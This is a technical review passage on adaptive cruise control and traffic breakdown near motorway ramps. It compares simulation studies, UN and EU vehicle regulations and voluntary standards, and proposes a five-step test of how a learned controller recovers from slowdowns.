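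Designers can make a controller brake less sharply when another car cuts in. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, point out that the IDM brakes as if the car ahead might make an emergency stop at any moment. They added a second calculation that assumes the car ahead will keep its current acceleration for the next few seconds. When the IDM gives extreme braking but the second calculation does not, the controller brakes at about its comfortable deceleration.

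In one simulation, two cars were travelling at 80 km/h when one cut in 10 metres ahead of the other. The original Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) braked the following car at up to 8 m/s², while the modified controller kept to about 2 m/s². Both slowed it to just under 70 km/h, so gentler braking did not cause a deeper slowdown. When the car cutting in was 30 km/h slower, both controllers initially braked near the maximum. The smallest gap was then 4 metres with the modified controller and 5.5 metres with the IDM. Engineers have put the modified controller, with further confidential changes, into test cars.

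### Fixed headways and tolerated gaps

Researchers have disagreed about ACC near ramps for more than two decades. Davis's *Effect of adaptive cruise control systems on mixed traffic flow* cites a 2001 report by Treiber and Helbing that equipping 20 percent of cars with ACC could eliminate nearly all congestion on a German autobahn. In 2003, Kerner found that ACC cars might cause congestion at bottlenecks.

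Kerner's 2016 single-lane study produced both outcomes. The main road carried 2,000 cars per hour, and up to about 320 more joined from a ramp. The human drivers followed a three-phase model. The ACC cars had a fixed desired headway of 1.1 seconds and could accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², except where a separate safety rule required harder braking.

When all drivers were human, traffic had a 0.375 probability of breaking down within 30 minutes. When 20 percent of the cars used ACC with K₁ = 0.14 and K₂ = 0.9, the probability fell to 0.1, and with 30 percent no breakdown occurred. A share of 10 percent made little difference.

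Four other settings, with K₁ between 0.2 and 0.7, satisfied the string-stability condition but considerably increased the probability of breakdown when just 5 percent of cars had ACC. For K₁ = 0.2, the harm was greatest at a share of about 30 percent. At higher shares, long groups of ACC cars began to form and damp the disturbances, and traffic made up entirely of ACC cars flowed freely.

Kerner attributes the harm to how ACC cars respond to merging cars. Suppose a car merges 20 metres ahead of an ACC car, with both travelling at 30 m/s. The ACC car's target gap is 33 metres, so it is 13 metres too close. With K₁ = 0.14, it brakes at about 1.8 m/s². With K₁ = 0.5, the rule gives 6.5 m/s², but the car brakes at its cap of 3 m/s². A human driver in the model does not have to brake while the gap stays within the tolerated range.

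Another possible explanation is that the harmful settings were too close to the stability limit, though one of Kerner's other results counts against it. All four harmful settings exceed the required K₂ by less than 0.03 s⁻¹, while the helpful setting exceeds it by about 0.07. But cars with K₁ = 0.1 and K₂ = 0.55, which are string unstable, improved traffic almost as much as the helpful setting did. In this model, a weak response to the gap protected free flow better than string stability did.

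Kerner's alternative is an ACC with no fixed headway. Like the human drivers in the three-phase model, it matches the speed of the car ahead without correcting the gap, as long as the gap is within a tolerated range.

*Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow* compares this design with a fixed-headway ACC when 2 percent of cars are automated, so nearly all the automated cars drive alone among human drivers. Both designs used a speed-difference constant of 0.6 s⁻¹. The fixed-headway ACC had a K₁ of 0.3 s⁻² and a desired headway of 1.3 seconds, while the other design allowed headways of up to 1.4 seconds. The fixed-headway cars increased the probability of breakdown, but cars with the other design did not change it.

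Each probability comes from 40 simulated half-hours, so a value near one half has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. A small effect of the tolerant cars could therefore have gone unnoticed. *Effect of Driver Behavior on Spatiotemporal Congested Traffic Patterns at Highway Bottlenecks* had made the stronger claim that such cars can prevent both breakdown and moving jams without making the ride less comfortable.

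### A controller that accelerates harder out of a jam

Kesting and colleagues tried to improve traffic by changing an ACC car's settings according to where it is. *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics* had already proposed three driving styles for this. In the 2009 version, a car leaving a jam doubles its maximum acceleration, from 1.4 to 2.8 m/s², and halves its desired headway, from 1.5 to 0.75 seconds. At a bottleneck, it multiplies its normal maximum acceleration by 1.5 and its normal headway by 0.7. When approaching a jam, it brakes earlier and more gently.

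The researchers simulated a two-lane motorway with a ramp and gradually increased the traffic until it broke down. Human drivers followed an IDM-type rule with fixed settings. With 20 percent ACC cars, the road carried 6 to 8 percent more traffic before breakdown, based on 1,000 runs for each scenario. With 50 percent ACC cars, it carried about 16 to 21 percent more, and jam outflow rose by 12 to 16 percent. Outflow increased faster than the ACC share because slow trucks and drivers ahead held back the ACC cars when there were only a few.

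Higher acceleration achieved little by itself. When the desired headway stayed the same, raising the maximum acceleration by 50 or 100 percent did not noticeably change the flow that the road could carry before breakdown. Their formula for the theoretical maximum flow helps to explain why. It is equivalent to

maximum flow = 1/(T + L/v₀)

where T is the desired headway, v₀ the desired speed and L the length of a car plus its standstill gap. Acceleration does not appear. If L is 7 metres and v₀ is 120 km/h, cutting T from 1.5 to 1.05 seconds raises the maximum from about 2,100 to 2,860 cars per hour.

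Jam outflow rose noticeably only when the cars had both a higher acceleration setting and a shorter desired headway. A likely reason is that a car that accelerates slowly falls behind the car ahead, so it cannot use the shorter headway until it catches up.

These gains depend on the cars following closely. The simulated cars respond without delay, but a car with the two-second response times that Makridis and colleagues measured could not safely follow 0.75 seconds behind another. The simulation also does not isolate the effect of an acceleration cap, because the IDM's maximum acceleration affects braking too.

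### How the human-driver model changes the result

The table compares the simulations by ACC share. The three-phase results are Kerner's, and the IDM-type results are from Kesting and colleagues.

| ACC design | Human drivers | ACC share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed headway, K₁ = 0.3 | Three-phase | 2% | Breakdown more likely |
| Tolerated range of gaps | Three-phase | 2% | No change |
| Fixed headway, K₁ = 0.2 to 0.7 | Three-phase | 5% | Breakdown more likely |
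| Fixed headway, K₁ = 0.2 | Three-phase | 30% | Breakdown more likely still |
| Fixed headway, K₁ = 0.14 | Three-phase | 20% | Breakdown probability falls from 0.375 to 0.1 |
| Fixed headway, K₁ = 0.14 | Three-phase | 30% | No breakdown |
| Settings adapted to traffic | IDM-type | 20% | 6 to 8% more flow before breakdown |
| Settings adapted to traffic | IDM-type | 50% | 16 to 21% more flow before breakdown |

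The two groups differ in both their controllers and their human-driver models, so the table does not show which difference accounts for the disagreement. The human-driver model alone can affect the outcome. Drivers in three-phase models tolerate a car that merges closely ahead, so an ACC car that brakes for it creates a disturbance that those drivers would not have created. Drivers in IDM-type models would brake too, so replacing some of them with ACC cars adds less disturbance.

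Kerner dismisses all simulations that use standard human-driver models, including those of Kesting and colleagues. This goes too far, because Treiber and colleagues produced nucleated breakdown with one such model, the IDM. Kerner also acknowledges that many studies with standard models found, as the three-phase simulation did, that a share of about 30 percent ACC cars can suppress congestion. The finding that small shares of ACC cars cause harm is less robust, because it depends on human drivers tolerating short gaps after a merge. The Hefei experiment supports some such tolerance, but it had no merging cars.

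### What recorded trajectories show

Lyu and colleagues based their driver models on road data rather than assumptions. They cut several collections of recorded trajectories into more than ten million overlapping four-second segments and fitted the IDM to each one. About 2.7 million of the segments show a human driver behind an automated car.

The fitted settings depended mainly on whether the following car was human-driven or automated, so human drivers behaved broadly the same behind automated cars as behind other human drivers. The main exception was the standstill gap, which tended to be small for humans behind automated cars. Lyu and colleagues relate this to the gaps that happened to occur in the selected segments, so the small gap is not good evidence that people deliberately follow automated cars more closely.

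Automated cars kept longer headways than human drivers at 10 m/s and shorter ones at 20 and 30 m/s. Adding automated cars therefore reduced the calculated flow at low speed and increased it at higher speeds. In simulations of a single-lane ring road, fully automated traffic had the lowest flow once the road was congested. The comparison is not entirely fair, because much of the high-speed data on automated cars came from motorways, while other data came from different kinds of road. A four-second recording is also too short to capture most of a recovery from a slowdown.

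Each car amplified disturbances slightly, and the effect accumulated along the line. Amplification was strongest in lines with many clustered automated cars. At 10 m/s, the 95th percentile of the amplification from the first car to the last reached about 3.5, which corresponds to 1.3 percent per car over 99 followers. That percentile reached about 1.4 at 20 m/s and stayed below 1.05 at 30 m/s. The waves that grew had periods of about a minute or more at 10 m/s and more than nine minutes at 20 m/s.

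Clustering also increased flow at the higher speeds, so the same arrangement can raise capacity and make traffic less stable. Automated cars may cluster without being instructed to. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars to choose lanes solely to increase their own speed. These cars and the human drivers tended to separate in a way that let both groups travel faster. The researchers had previously found similar cooperation in real traffic between human-driven cars and trucks.

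None of these recordings measures an effect on a road network, and the 100-vehicle experiment near Nashville could not isolate one. The flow and stability results of Lyu and colleagues come from simulations without lane changes or ramps. Their simulated waves moved upstream at about 7 to 11 km/h, slower than the 15 to 20 km/h seen on real roads.

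## What current rules and standards test

Carmakers can sell an ordinary ACC in Europe without showing any authority how it affects the cars behind it. UN regulations cover car-following only when the system also steers, and their numerical limits mainly concern collisions and headways, not whether a slowdown grows from one car to the next.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes these rules. Under a 1958 agreement, national authorities use them to approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale.

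### Two UN regulations in force

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself until it asks the driver to take over. It limits these systems to 130 km/h and to divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver remains responsible. According to EUR-Lex, EU law applies the regulation's requirements "on a voluntary base (if fitted)", so cars don't have to have such a system.

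The table compares the 01 series of Regulation 157 with the original version of Regulation 171. Clause numbers are in brackets.

| Subject | Regulation 157 | Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Braking leader | No collision even if the leader brakes fully (5.2.5.1); track test at 6 m/s² or more (Annex 5, 4.3.2) | No base test |
| Cut-in | No collision if the time to collision exceeds a set value (5.2.5.2) | Tests at 50 km/h behind a car at 10 km/h, and at 120 km/h behind a car at 70 km/h (Annex 4, 4.2.5.2.6) |
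| Stationary vehicle | Stop from any speed at which the system operates (5.2.4) | Stop from the speed the maker declares (Annex 4, 4.2.5.2.1) |
| Headway | 1.0 to 1.6 s up to 60 km/h, national rules above that (5.2.3.3) | National rules; for cars, a notice that the setting is below 2 s is enough (5.3.7.5) |
| Acceleration | No numerical limit | "Manageable" for the driver and surrounding traffic (5.3.6.3.1) |
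| Deceleration | Above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre (5.3.1.1) | "Manageable", unless safety requires more (5.3.6.3.1) |
| Recovery | Aim to recover the original safe state of motion (5.2.1) | No specific requirement |
| Traffic flow | Strategies against "significant string instability" (5.2.3.3) | Aim to avoid disrupting traffic (5.3.2.1) |

Regulation 157 requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is more than the speed difference in metres per second divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. A car travelling 10 m/s faster than the one that cuts in must therefore avoid a collision if it has more than about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

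A car can pass the braking test in Regulation 157 despite reacting late. Suppose it follows at 60 km/h with the minimum gap of 26.7 metres, and the leader brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². If the follower brakes at 5 m/s², it can start 1.3 seconds late and stop in time. The test would record only that the car did not hit the leader, although a delay that long could make a line of cars string unstable.

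Neither regulation sets a minimum acceleration, so a car could take a minute to regain its speed after a slowdown and still pass all the collision tests.

### How the regulations treat string stability

UNECE Regulation 157 defines string instability as the amplification of a speed disturbance by the following vehicle (clause 2.21). Clause 5.2.3.3 covers cases where the car is too close to the vehicle ahead because that vehicle has cut in or braked. The car must restore its following distance without harsh braking, using strategies "aiming to address significant string instability in order to not disrupt traffic flow".

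This clause is a legal requirement, but it doesn't specify how much amplification is significant or what disturbance to test. It also concerns gaps that have fallen below the minimum distance, so it doesn't require a car to catch up when it falls far behind a leader pulling out of a jam.

The tests come closer to measuring recovery. On the track, the car must follow a leader whose speed varies, for instance following a recorded speed profile (Annex 5, 4.3.2). On public roads, testers must observe how the car responds both when a leader brakes and when it accelerates. They must also observe the car approaching stop-and-go traffic at least ten times (Annex 6, table A6/1).

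The normal schedule includes five hours in heavy congestion, which the regulation defines as frequent braking and acceleration at an average speed of 15 to 55 km/h. The testers record the car's speed and acceleration, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the speed difference between them (Annex 6, 7.1). They could use these data to calculate how much the car amplifies each disturbance, but the regulation requires a numerical evaluation only of time gaps and position in the lane. It also requires a judgement, which may be qualitative, of whether the car brakes for no reason and whether it cooperates when others merge (7.3.3 and 7.3.4).

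The headway table may improve string stability more than the clause that mentions it. Between 50 and 60 km/h, the minimum gap grows from 20.8 to 26.7 metres, or about 2.1 metres for each extra metre per second. This slope replaces the headway τ in the stability condition for linear ACC. With K₁ = 0.3 s⁻², a car that kept exactly the minimum distance would need a K₂ of about 0.16 s⁻¹, compared with about 0.39 s⁻¹ for a fixed headway of 1.6 seconds.

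These gaps also limit flow. If every car were 5 metres long and kept the minimum distance at 50 km/h, a lane would carry about 1,940 cars per hour. Dutch motorway data from Yuan and colleagues imply about 2,150 per lane for a queue moving at that speed. A headway rule written for safety can reduce the outflow from a queue while making the cars in it more stable.

Regulation 171 is less specific about traffic. A system "shall aim to" avoid disrupting traffic, and UNECE explains in the introduction that it uses this phrase for requirements that a system should generally meet but may not always be able to. Testers check this requirement only on public roads (Annex 4, table A4/1), and the regulation sets no numerical pass threshold.

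The later 01 series of amendments, which the UN forum has adopted, goes further and includes maintaining string stability among its aims, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations. The amendments also allow the car to start some manoeuvres itself and to skip some requests for the driver to put their hands on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in 2026 a working party approved a draft 02 series that extends these permissions, although Norway's representative warned that assistance might come too close to automated driving.

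### The new UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 the forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. One of the two texts is UN Regulation 185, for countries that use the 1958 system of approval (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) dates to 24 June.

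Regulation 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July. Governments had six months to object to Regulation 171 after such a notice (United Nations, 2024), and on the same schedule Regulation 185 could not take effect before about 30 January 2027.

Its method differs from Regulation 157's. Japan's representative explained that both new texts rely more on the maker's safety management, a safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the session reports). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Makers would still test in simulation, on a track and on roads, but would have more say in which tests they use to support the safety case.

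This approach could include evidence about traffic flow without a new clause for every manoeuvre. It could also leave traffic flow out if neither the maker nor the authority regarded a slow recovery as a safety problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a guidance document that went to the forum in November 2026 covers driving in nominal, critical and failure situations. Recovery from an ordinary slowdown would count as a nominal situation.

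The EU has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The European Commission says that assessment under these rules "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" of each use. These scenarios include following another car and responding to a cut-in. The rules were written for small series of up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended them in March 2026. According to the recitals, as reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on European law, the Commission is lifting the limit first for automated valet parking, where motorway congestion does not arise.

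### Voluntary standards, consumer ratings and national rules

ISO 15622, the international standard for ACC, applies to the ordinary systems that the UN regulations leave out. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The 2018 edition requires the shortest headway setting to be at least 0.8 seconds, and at least one setting to lie between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. Above 72 km/h, acceleration may not exceed 2 m/s², and average deceleration over two seconds may not exceed 3.5 m/s². Both limits are higher at low speed.

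These are upper limits, so they protect occupants and following drivers from abrupt changes but permit a very slow recovery. The openpilot cap described earlier, about 0.63 m/s² at 90 km/h, is well below the acceleration limit. The standard has no string-stability test either, and it permits the 0.8-second headway at which Kerner's ACC cars become unstable.

Euro NCAP, a consumer testing programme, also grades assisted driving. Its tests include stationary, slower and braking cars, and cut-ins. A poor grade may reduce a car's sales, but the car can still be sold. Euro NCAP could therefore introduce a recovery test sooner than regulators could, although buyers might care little about a benefit that goes mostly to the drivers behind them.

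The United States does not approve cars before sale. Makers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls. No federal standard specifies how ACC must follow other cars. In 2021 the agency issued an order that also focuses on collisions, requiring companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. In January 2026 the US representative at the UN talks announced plans to publish the draft global technical regulation for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

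In September 2025, China published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed together, with a proposed starting date of January 2027. China's representative told the same UN meeting that the country's automated driving regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions.

### How a learned controller gets approved

Neither UN regulation in force has a separate approval route for learned controllers. Authorities approve the vehicle and its whole system together, so a neural network has to meet the same requirements as a handwritten rule. The manufacturer supplies much of the evidence, because no authority could test every situation in which a network might behave differently.

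Under Regulation 171, the maker declares what the system can do, for example the highest speed from which it can stop behind a stationary car. The maker must have evidence that the system succeeds in at least 90 percent of the corresponding tests (Annex 3, Appendix 4). The authority then runs each base test twice, adding a third run if one fails, and the system needs two successes to pass (Annex 4, 3.1.6.2).

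Two or three runs reveal little about a controller whose behaviour varies. If a system succeeded in only 70 percent of runs, and the runs were independent, it would still pass this check about 78 percent of the time. The authority may ask for more runs, and it also varies the conditions to see whether the system changes its strategy unreasonably. A supplement proposed in 2026 would clarify the repeatability of tests for "non-rule-based" algorithms, such as learned controllers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

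An audit can cover what the tests cannot, such as how the maker chose its training data or checked a retrained network. UNECE Regulation 157 requires the maker to show that it manages safety from design to decommissioning, tracks failures and carries out regular independent internal audits (Annex 4, 3.5). But a maker with a sound process for preventing collisions could still produce a controller that is slow to leave a jam, if nobody had listed that as a fault.

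Under Regulation 157, simulation can supplement the required track and road tests but cannot replace them (Annex 4, 4.2). For Regulation 171, UNECE recommends judging a simulation by its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose (Annex 5). The manufacturer should compare the simulation with real measurements, identify the inputs that affect the results most, and be able to repeat a run exactly even if the model contains random elements.

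Fitness for purpose would be the hardest of these to show for traffic flow. Simulating a cut-in mainly requires accurate models of the car, its sensors and one other vehicle, but simulating a queue also requires a model of human drivers, and the simulated effect of ACC can depend on the choice of driver model. A simulation that an authority accepts for collision tests may therefore be unsuitable for predicting congestion.

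Makers must keep monitoring their systems after sale. Regulation 171 requires them to notify the authority of crashes that happen while the system is on, or within five seconds of it being on, if someone needs medical help or an airbag or similar restraint deploys (7.2.1). Their annual reports must also include the distance driven, how often the driver became unavailable and how often the system switched itself off. None of the required figures would show that a controller had lengthened a queue. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) reports that in 2025 the UN forum adopted guidance on sharing incident information between authorities, by 41 votes to none.

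A software update can change a car's acceleration without changing its hardware, so each approved version must be identifiable (section 10). When a maker changes the system's characteristics, the authority decides whether to extend the approval, request more tests or require a new approval (section 11). A retrained network might command gentler acceleration and still pass every collision test. The authority could not compare its recovery with the earlier version's unless the earlier measurement had been recorded.

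UN negotiators are also drafting a risk management framework for artificial intelligence in vehicles. According to a progress report listed by GlobalAutoRegs, they had identified nine common practices but had not yet decided whether to add human oversight and controllability.

### Who wants traffic-flow requirements, and the objections

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which runs the OpenACC database, has pressed for closer attention to car-following. In January 2020, while negotiators were drafting Regulation 157, it submitted a speed profile for car-following tests and comments on the test protocols. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists both documents. The regulation now suggests a realistic speed profile as an example, but the authority chooses the profile.

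*Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control on motorway traffic*, a 2021 paper by Ciuffo and colleagues at the JRC, draws on the tests of ten ACC cars in Hungary. It recommends functional requirements to keep future automated systems from repeating the instability of commercial ACC.

One objection is that vehicle regulators exist to prevent crashes, while road authorities handle traffic flow. For example, in 2021 talks on extending Regulation 157, Korea's expert pointed out that traffic rules govern time gaps, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A vehicle regulation that set its own headway above 60 km/h could conflict with national law.

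This is a good reason to leave headways to national law, but a weaker reason to ignore traffic flow altogether. Both regulations already mention disruption to traffic, and vehicle approval has long covered noise and exhaust emissions, which mostly harm people outside the car. String instability can also affect safety, because cars further back have to brake harder.

The objection that a car's effect on traffic depends on the other cars is harder to answer. In Kerner's simulations, some string-stable ACC cars made traffic breakdown more likely, while one string-unstable design made it less likely. An authority that required string stability could therefore approve a harmful controller and reject a helpful one. It can avoid part of this problem by regulating only what it can measure with two cars, such as how much the follower amplifies a given change of speed, but it could not then claim that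 every approved car improves traffic.

Manufacturers also want to be free to tune acceleration for comfort, since some drivers prefer gentle acceleration and others want to close a gap quickly. A fixed minimum acceleration would restrict this choice and might be unsuitable for a heavily loaded vehicle or a slippery road. OICA and CLEPA, the industry associations for carmakers and suppliers, commented on proposed deceleration thresholds during the same 2020 talks.

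A limit on overshoot would give makers more design freedom. A car with capped acceleration can follow a larger speed gain without overshooting if its headway is longer, so a maker could keep the gentle acceleration by lengthening the headway. However, longer headways would reduce the number of cars the road can carry.

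## A test procedure that covers acceleration as well as braking

Traffic researchers have published most of the methods needed to measure how a learned ACC recovers from a slowdown. The table combines them into a proposed five-step test. No authority has adopted it, and its thresholds would need trials before anyone used them to approve a car.

| Step | Input | Measurement | Pass criterion | Likely failure |
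|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small waves | Leader's speed varies by 1 m/s either way, at five average speeds and six periods | Ratio G of the follower's speed variation to the leader's | G is at most 1 in every run, within measurement error | Slow waves grow at low speed |
| 2. Slowdown and recovery | Leader slows from 30 m/s to 20, 10 or 0 m/s, then recovers at 0.5, 1 or 2 m/s² | Restart delay, surplus gap, overshoot, time to regain headway | For recoveries at up to 1 m/s²: delay of at most 1.75 s, overshoot of at most 3 km/h, headway regained within 30 s of matching the leader's speed | A low acceleration cap leaves a large surplus gap |
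| 3. Simulated ramp | Cars merge into a nearly full road on which 20 percent of cars run the controller | Breakdown probability, delay before breakdown, smallest triggering impulse | Breakdown is no more likely at any flow than with human drivers alone | The controller brakes hard behind merging cars |
| 4. Mixed traffic | Step 3 with ACC shares from 2 to 100 percent, under a two-phase and a three-phase model of human drivers | As in step 3 | The controller passes at every share under both models | Traffic suffers at intermediate shares |
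| 5. Crash safety | Emergency stops, cut-ins, and a leader that brakes again during its recovery | Smallest gap and stopping margin | No avoidable collision | The car is still accelerating when the leader brakes |

### Small waves and large slowdowns

With three headway settings, step 1 takes 90 runs. Fewer runs would be risky because even string-unstable ACC cars can damp some disturbances in platoons of moderate size, as *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* points out.

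The differences are also small. The string-stable ACC cars in Kerner's two-lane simulation have a G of about 0.994 for a wave with a 40-second period. If an unstable car had a G of 1.006, the two followers' speed variations would differ by little more than one centimetre per second. A line of ten identical followers makes the difference easier to measure, because the variation shrinks by 6 percent if the cars are stable and grows by 6 percent if they are unstable.

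For step 2, testers could adapt the experiments in *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021). A human driver led two identical ACC cars, held a steady speed, slowed down and sped up again. The researchers varied the starting speed and the depth of the slowdown. For three of the four ACC systems, they ran 32 cycles at each of three speed levels and also varied the headway setting and engine mode. Step 2 also controls how hard the leader accelerates, because gentle acceleration would not reveal a low acceleration limit in the cars behind.

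The restart delay is the time between the leader setting off and the follower setting off. The 1.75-second limit is close to the 1.74-second average in Kerner's description of human drivers leaving a jam. If all cars waited 1.74 seconds, the earlier formula would give a jam outflow of about 1,810 cars per hour. One more second of delay per car would reduce the outflow to about 1,200.

The overshoot limit comes from *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, which allows 3 km/h because German speed enforcement tolerates that much. A limit based on traffic flow might differ.

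The limits on overshoot and time together restrict the surplus gap, because a car that exceeds the leader's speed by 3 km/h closes only 25 metres in 30 seconds. If the leader accelerates from standstill to 30 m/s at 1 m/s², a follower with a 1.2-second headway and a one-second delay would need to sustain at least 0.94 m/s². A car limited by the openpilot cap, which falls from 1 m/s² at standstill to 0.55 m/s² at 30 m/s, would fail. The requirement is still modest by human standards, as Jin (2025), in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, cites recent recordings in which passenger cars typically accelerated at 1.2 to 2.0 m/s².

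### A simulated ramp

Kerner and Klenov's road would suit step 3. It is 10 kilometres long, with a ramp at 6 kilometres and a 300-metre stretch where cars can merge. A tester could record a breakdown when the average speed just upstream of the ramp stays below 70 km/h for five minutes. More detectors further upstream would show whether the congestion stays at the ramp or travels away as a wide moving jam.

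Half-hour runs may be too short. In one simulation by Kerner and Klenov, free flow lasted 31.6 minutes before it broke down, so a half-hour run would have recorded no breakdown. One-hour runs would be safer. Testers should count a run without a breakdown as a delay of more than an hour, because leaving out such runs would make the typical delay look too short.

To find the smallest triggering impulse, the tester adds a burst of extra cars from the ramp and then returns the ramp flow to normal. Kerner and Klenov used bursts of about 8 to 47 cars, which were enough to cause a breakdown, but did not search for the smallest. In a model without randomness, repeatedly halving the range would find it within six runs. In a model with randomness, the tester could look for the burst size that causes a breakdown in half of the runs.

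The impulse test can detect a risk that breakdown probability misses. In a simulation described in *Failure of classical traffic flow theories*, traffic never broke down spontaneously within half an hour at flows below about 1,650 cars per hour. But a large enough disturbance could start a lasting queue at any flow above 1,585. Between those two flows, a test without impulses would find a breakdown probability of zero.

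The pass criterion comes from the same work and is based on a plot of the probability of breakdown against flow. If a traffic technology moves the curve towards higher flows, the road can carry more traffic at the same risk of breakdown.

### How many runs are enough

The number of independent runs needed to estimate a probability p to within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence, is approximately

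n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

For a probability near 10 percent and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09/0.0009, or about 384 runs. Kerner's 40 runs per flow give a margin of about 9 points. The smallest nonzero probability they can detect is 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. Estimating the difference between two controllers to within 3 points takes about 768 runs for each controller. If a controller causes no breakdown in 384 runs, its true breakdown probability could be as high as 0.8 percent.

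The runs must be independent, so each needs its own random arrivals and driver errors. Cutting one long simulation into 384 pieces would not make them independent, because a queue in one hour affects the next. Repeating Kerner and Klenov's 2025 model would give the same result every time, because it contains no randomness.

The test would need fewer runs if it measured the shift in the flow at which traffic breaks down, instead of the probability of breakdown at one flow. In the human-only simulations in *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow*, that probability rose from almost zero at 2,290 cars per hour to one at 2,360. If the curve between them is logistic, it rises by about one percentage point per extra car per hour near the 10 percent level. A margin of 3 points therefore corresponds to about three cars per hour, and a margin of 9 points to about ten.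 When 20 percent of cars had fixed-headway ACC, the maximum flow fell by 213 cars per hour, a drop large enough for 40 runs to detect easily.

The computing time is manageable. Human-only traffic and six ACC shares, each tested with three flows and two human-driver models, make 42 combinations. At 384 one-hour runs each, that is 16,128 simulated hours. If the simulator ran ten times faster than real time, 100 processors would finish in about 16 hours.

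### ACC shares and models of human drivers

A controller can do well when every car uses it and still cause trouble in mixed traffic. The table shows the highest flow, in cars per hour, at which free flow could persist past the ramp in Kerner's three-phase simulations. The fixed-headway ACC had a desired headway of 1.3 seconds and constants that made it string stable, so it would pass a test for small waves. The other design, described earlier, allows a range of gaps.

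| ACC share | Fixed headway | Tolerated range of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,360 | 2,360 |
| 2% | 2,330 | 2,360 |
| 20% | 2,147 | 2,371 |
| 100% | 2,323 | 2,353 |

A test of the fixed-headway design in which every car used ACC would show a loss of less than 2 percent, but the loss was 9 percent when 20 percent of cars used it. *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow* reports that the harm in related simulations peaked at a share of about 35 percent. Step 4 should therefore include ACC shares of 2, 10, 20, 35, 50 and 100 percent.

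All these figures depend on Kerner's model of human drivers. The IDM can also reproduce nucleated breakdown, so a fair test needs both a two-phase and a three-phase model. A tester could use Kerner and Klenov's earlier random model and Treiber and Kesting's noisy IDM, both fitted to detector data from the same ramp.

If a controller passes under one model and fails under the other, the tester should publish both results, because an average would hide the disagreement. The tester should also find out where the simulated drivers behave differently. If they differ in how they respond to a car that merges closely ahead, recordings from a real ramp could show which model is closer to real driving. Until then, the maker should not claim that the controller improves traffic.

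### Braking again during a recovery

Braking tests usually begin with one car following another at a steady speed. A car that accelerates harder out of a jam creates another risk, because the leader may brake again while the follower is still speeding up. Step 5 therefore includes a leader that starts to speed up again and then brakes to a stop three, six or nine seconds later. It should also include a stationary car, since Zhou and colleagues warn that radar is more likely to lose slow or stationary objects.

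Passing such tests cannot prove that a learned controller is safe. Jin argues that statistical methods such as reinforcement learning cannot guarantee a very low fatality rate, such as one per billion hours of driving, because there are too many unusual situations. To demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence, a maker would need about three billion hours of driving without a fatal crash. A rule that limits when the car may accelerate can provide stronger evidence.

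In the second part of the same study, Jin derives such a rule by asking at every moment what would happen if the leader braked to a stop. The car may drive normally, which includes accelerating, only if

z ≥ ζ + vτ′ + v²/(2b) − u²/(2b_u)

Here z is the distance between the two cars' rear bumpers, v is the follower's speed and u is the leader's. ζ is both a comfortable spacing at standstill (7 metres) and the minimum allowed value of z, and τ′ is the reaction time (one second). The follower can brake at b, and the leader is assumed to brake at no more than b_u. When the condition fails, the follower brakes just hard enough to stop in the distance that would remain if the leader stopped.

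Suppose b and b_u are both 5 m/s². If both cars are doing 25 m/s, the follower needs a spacing of 32 metres. If the follower overshoots to 28 m/s, it needs about 51 metres. Overshoot is therefore acceptable while a large surplus gap remains, but the follower has to slow down before the surplus is gone.

Jin proves that a car following this rule never collides with the leader, never reverses and never brakes harder than b. The proof assumes that the follower can brake at least as hard as it expects the leader to brake, and that the leader brakes no harder than expected. It also does not cover a follower that starts too close to the leader. At 25 m/s, this happens when a car cuts in at the same speed and leaves a spacing of less than 17.5 metres, which is a gap of 12.5 metres for a follower 5 metres long. Close cut-ins therefore still need track tests.

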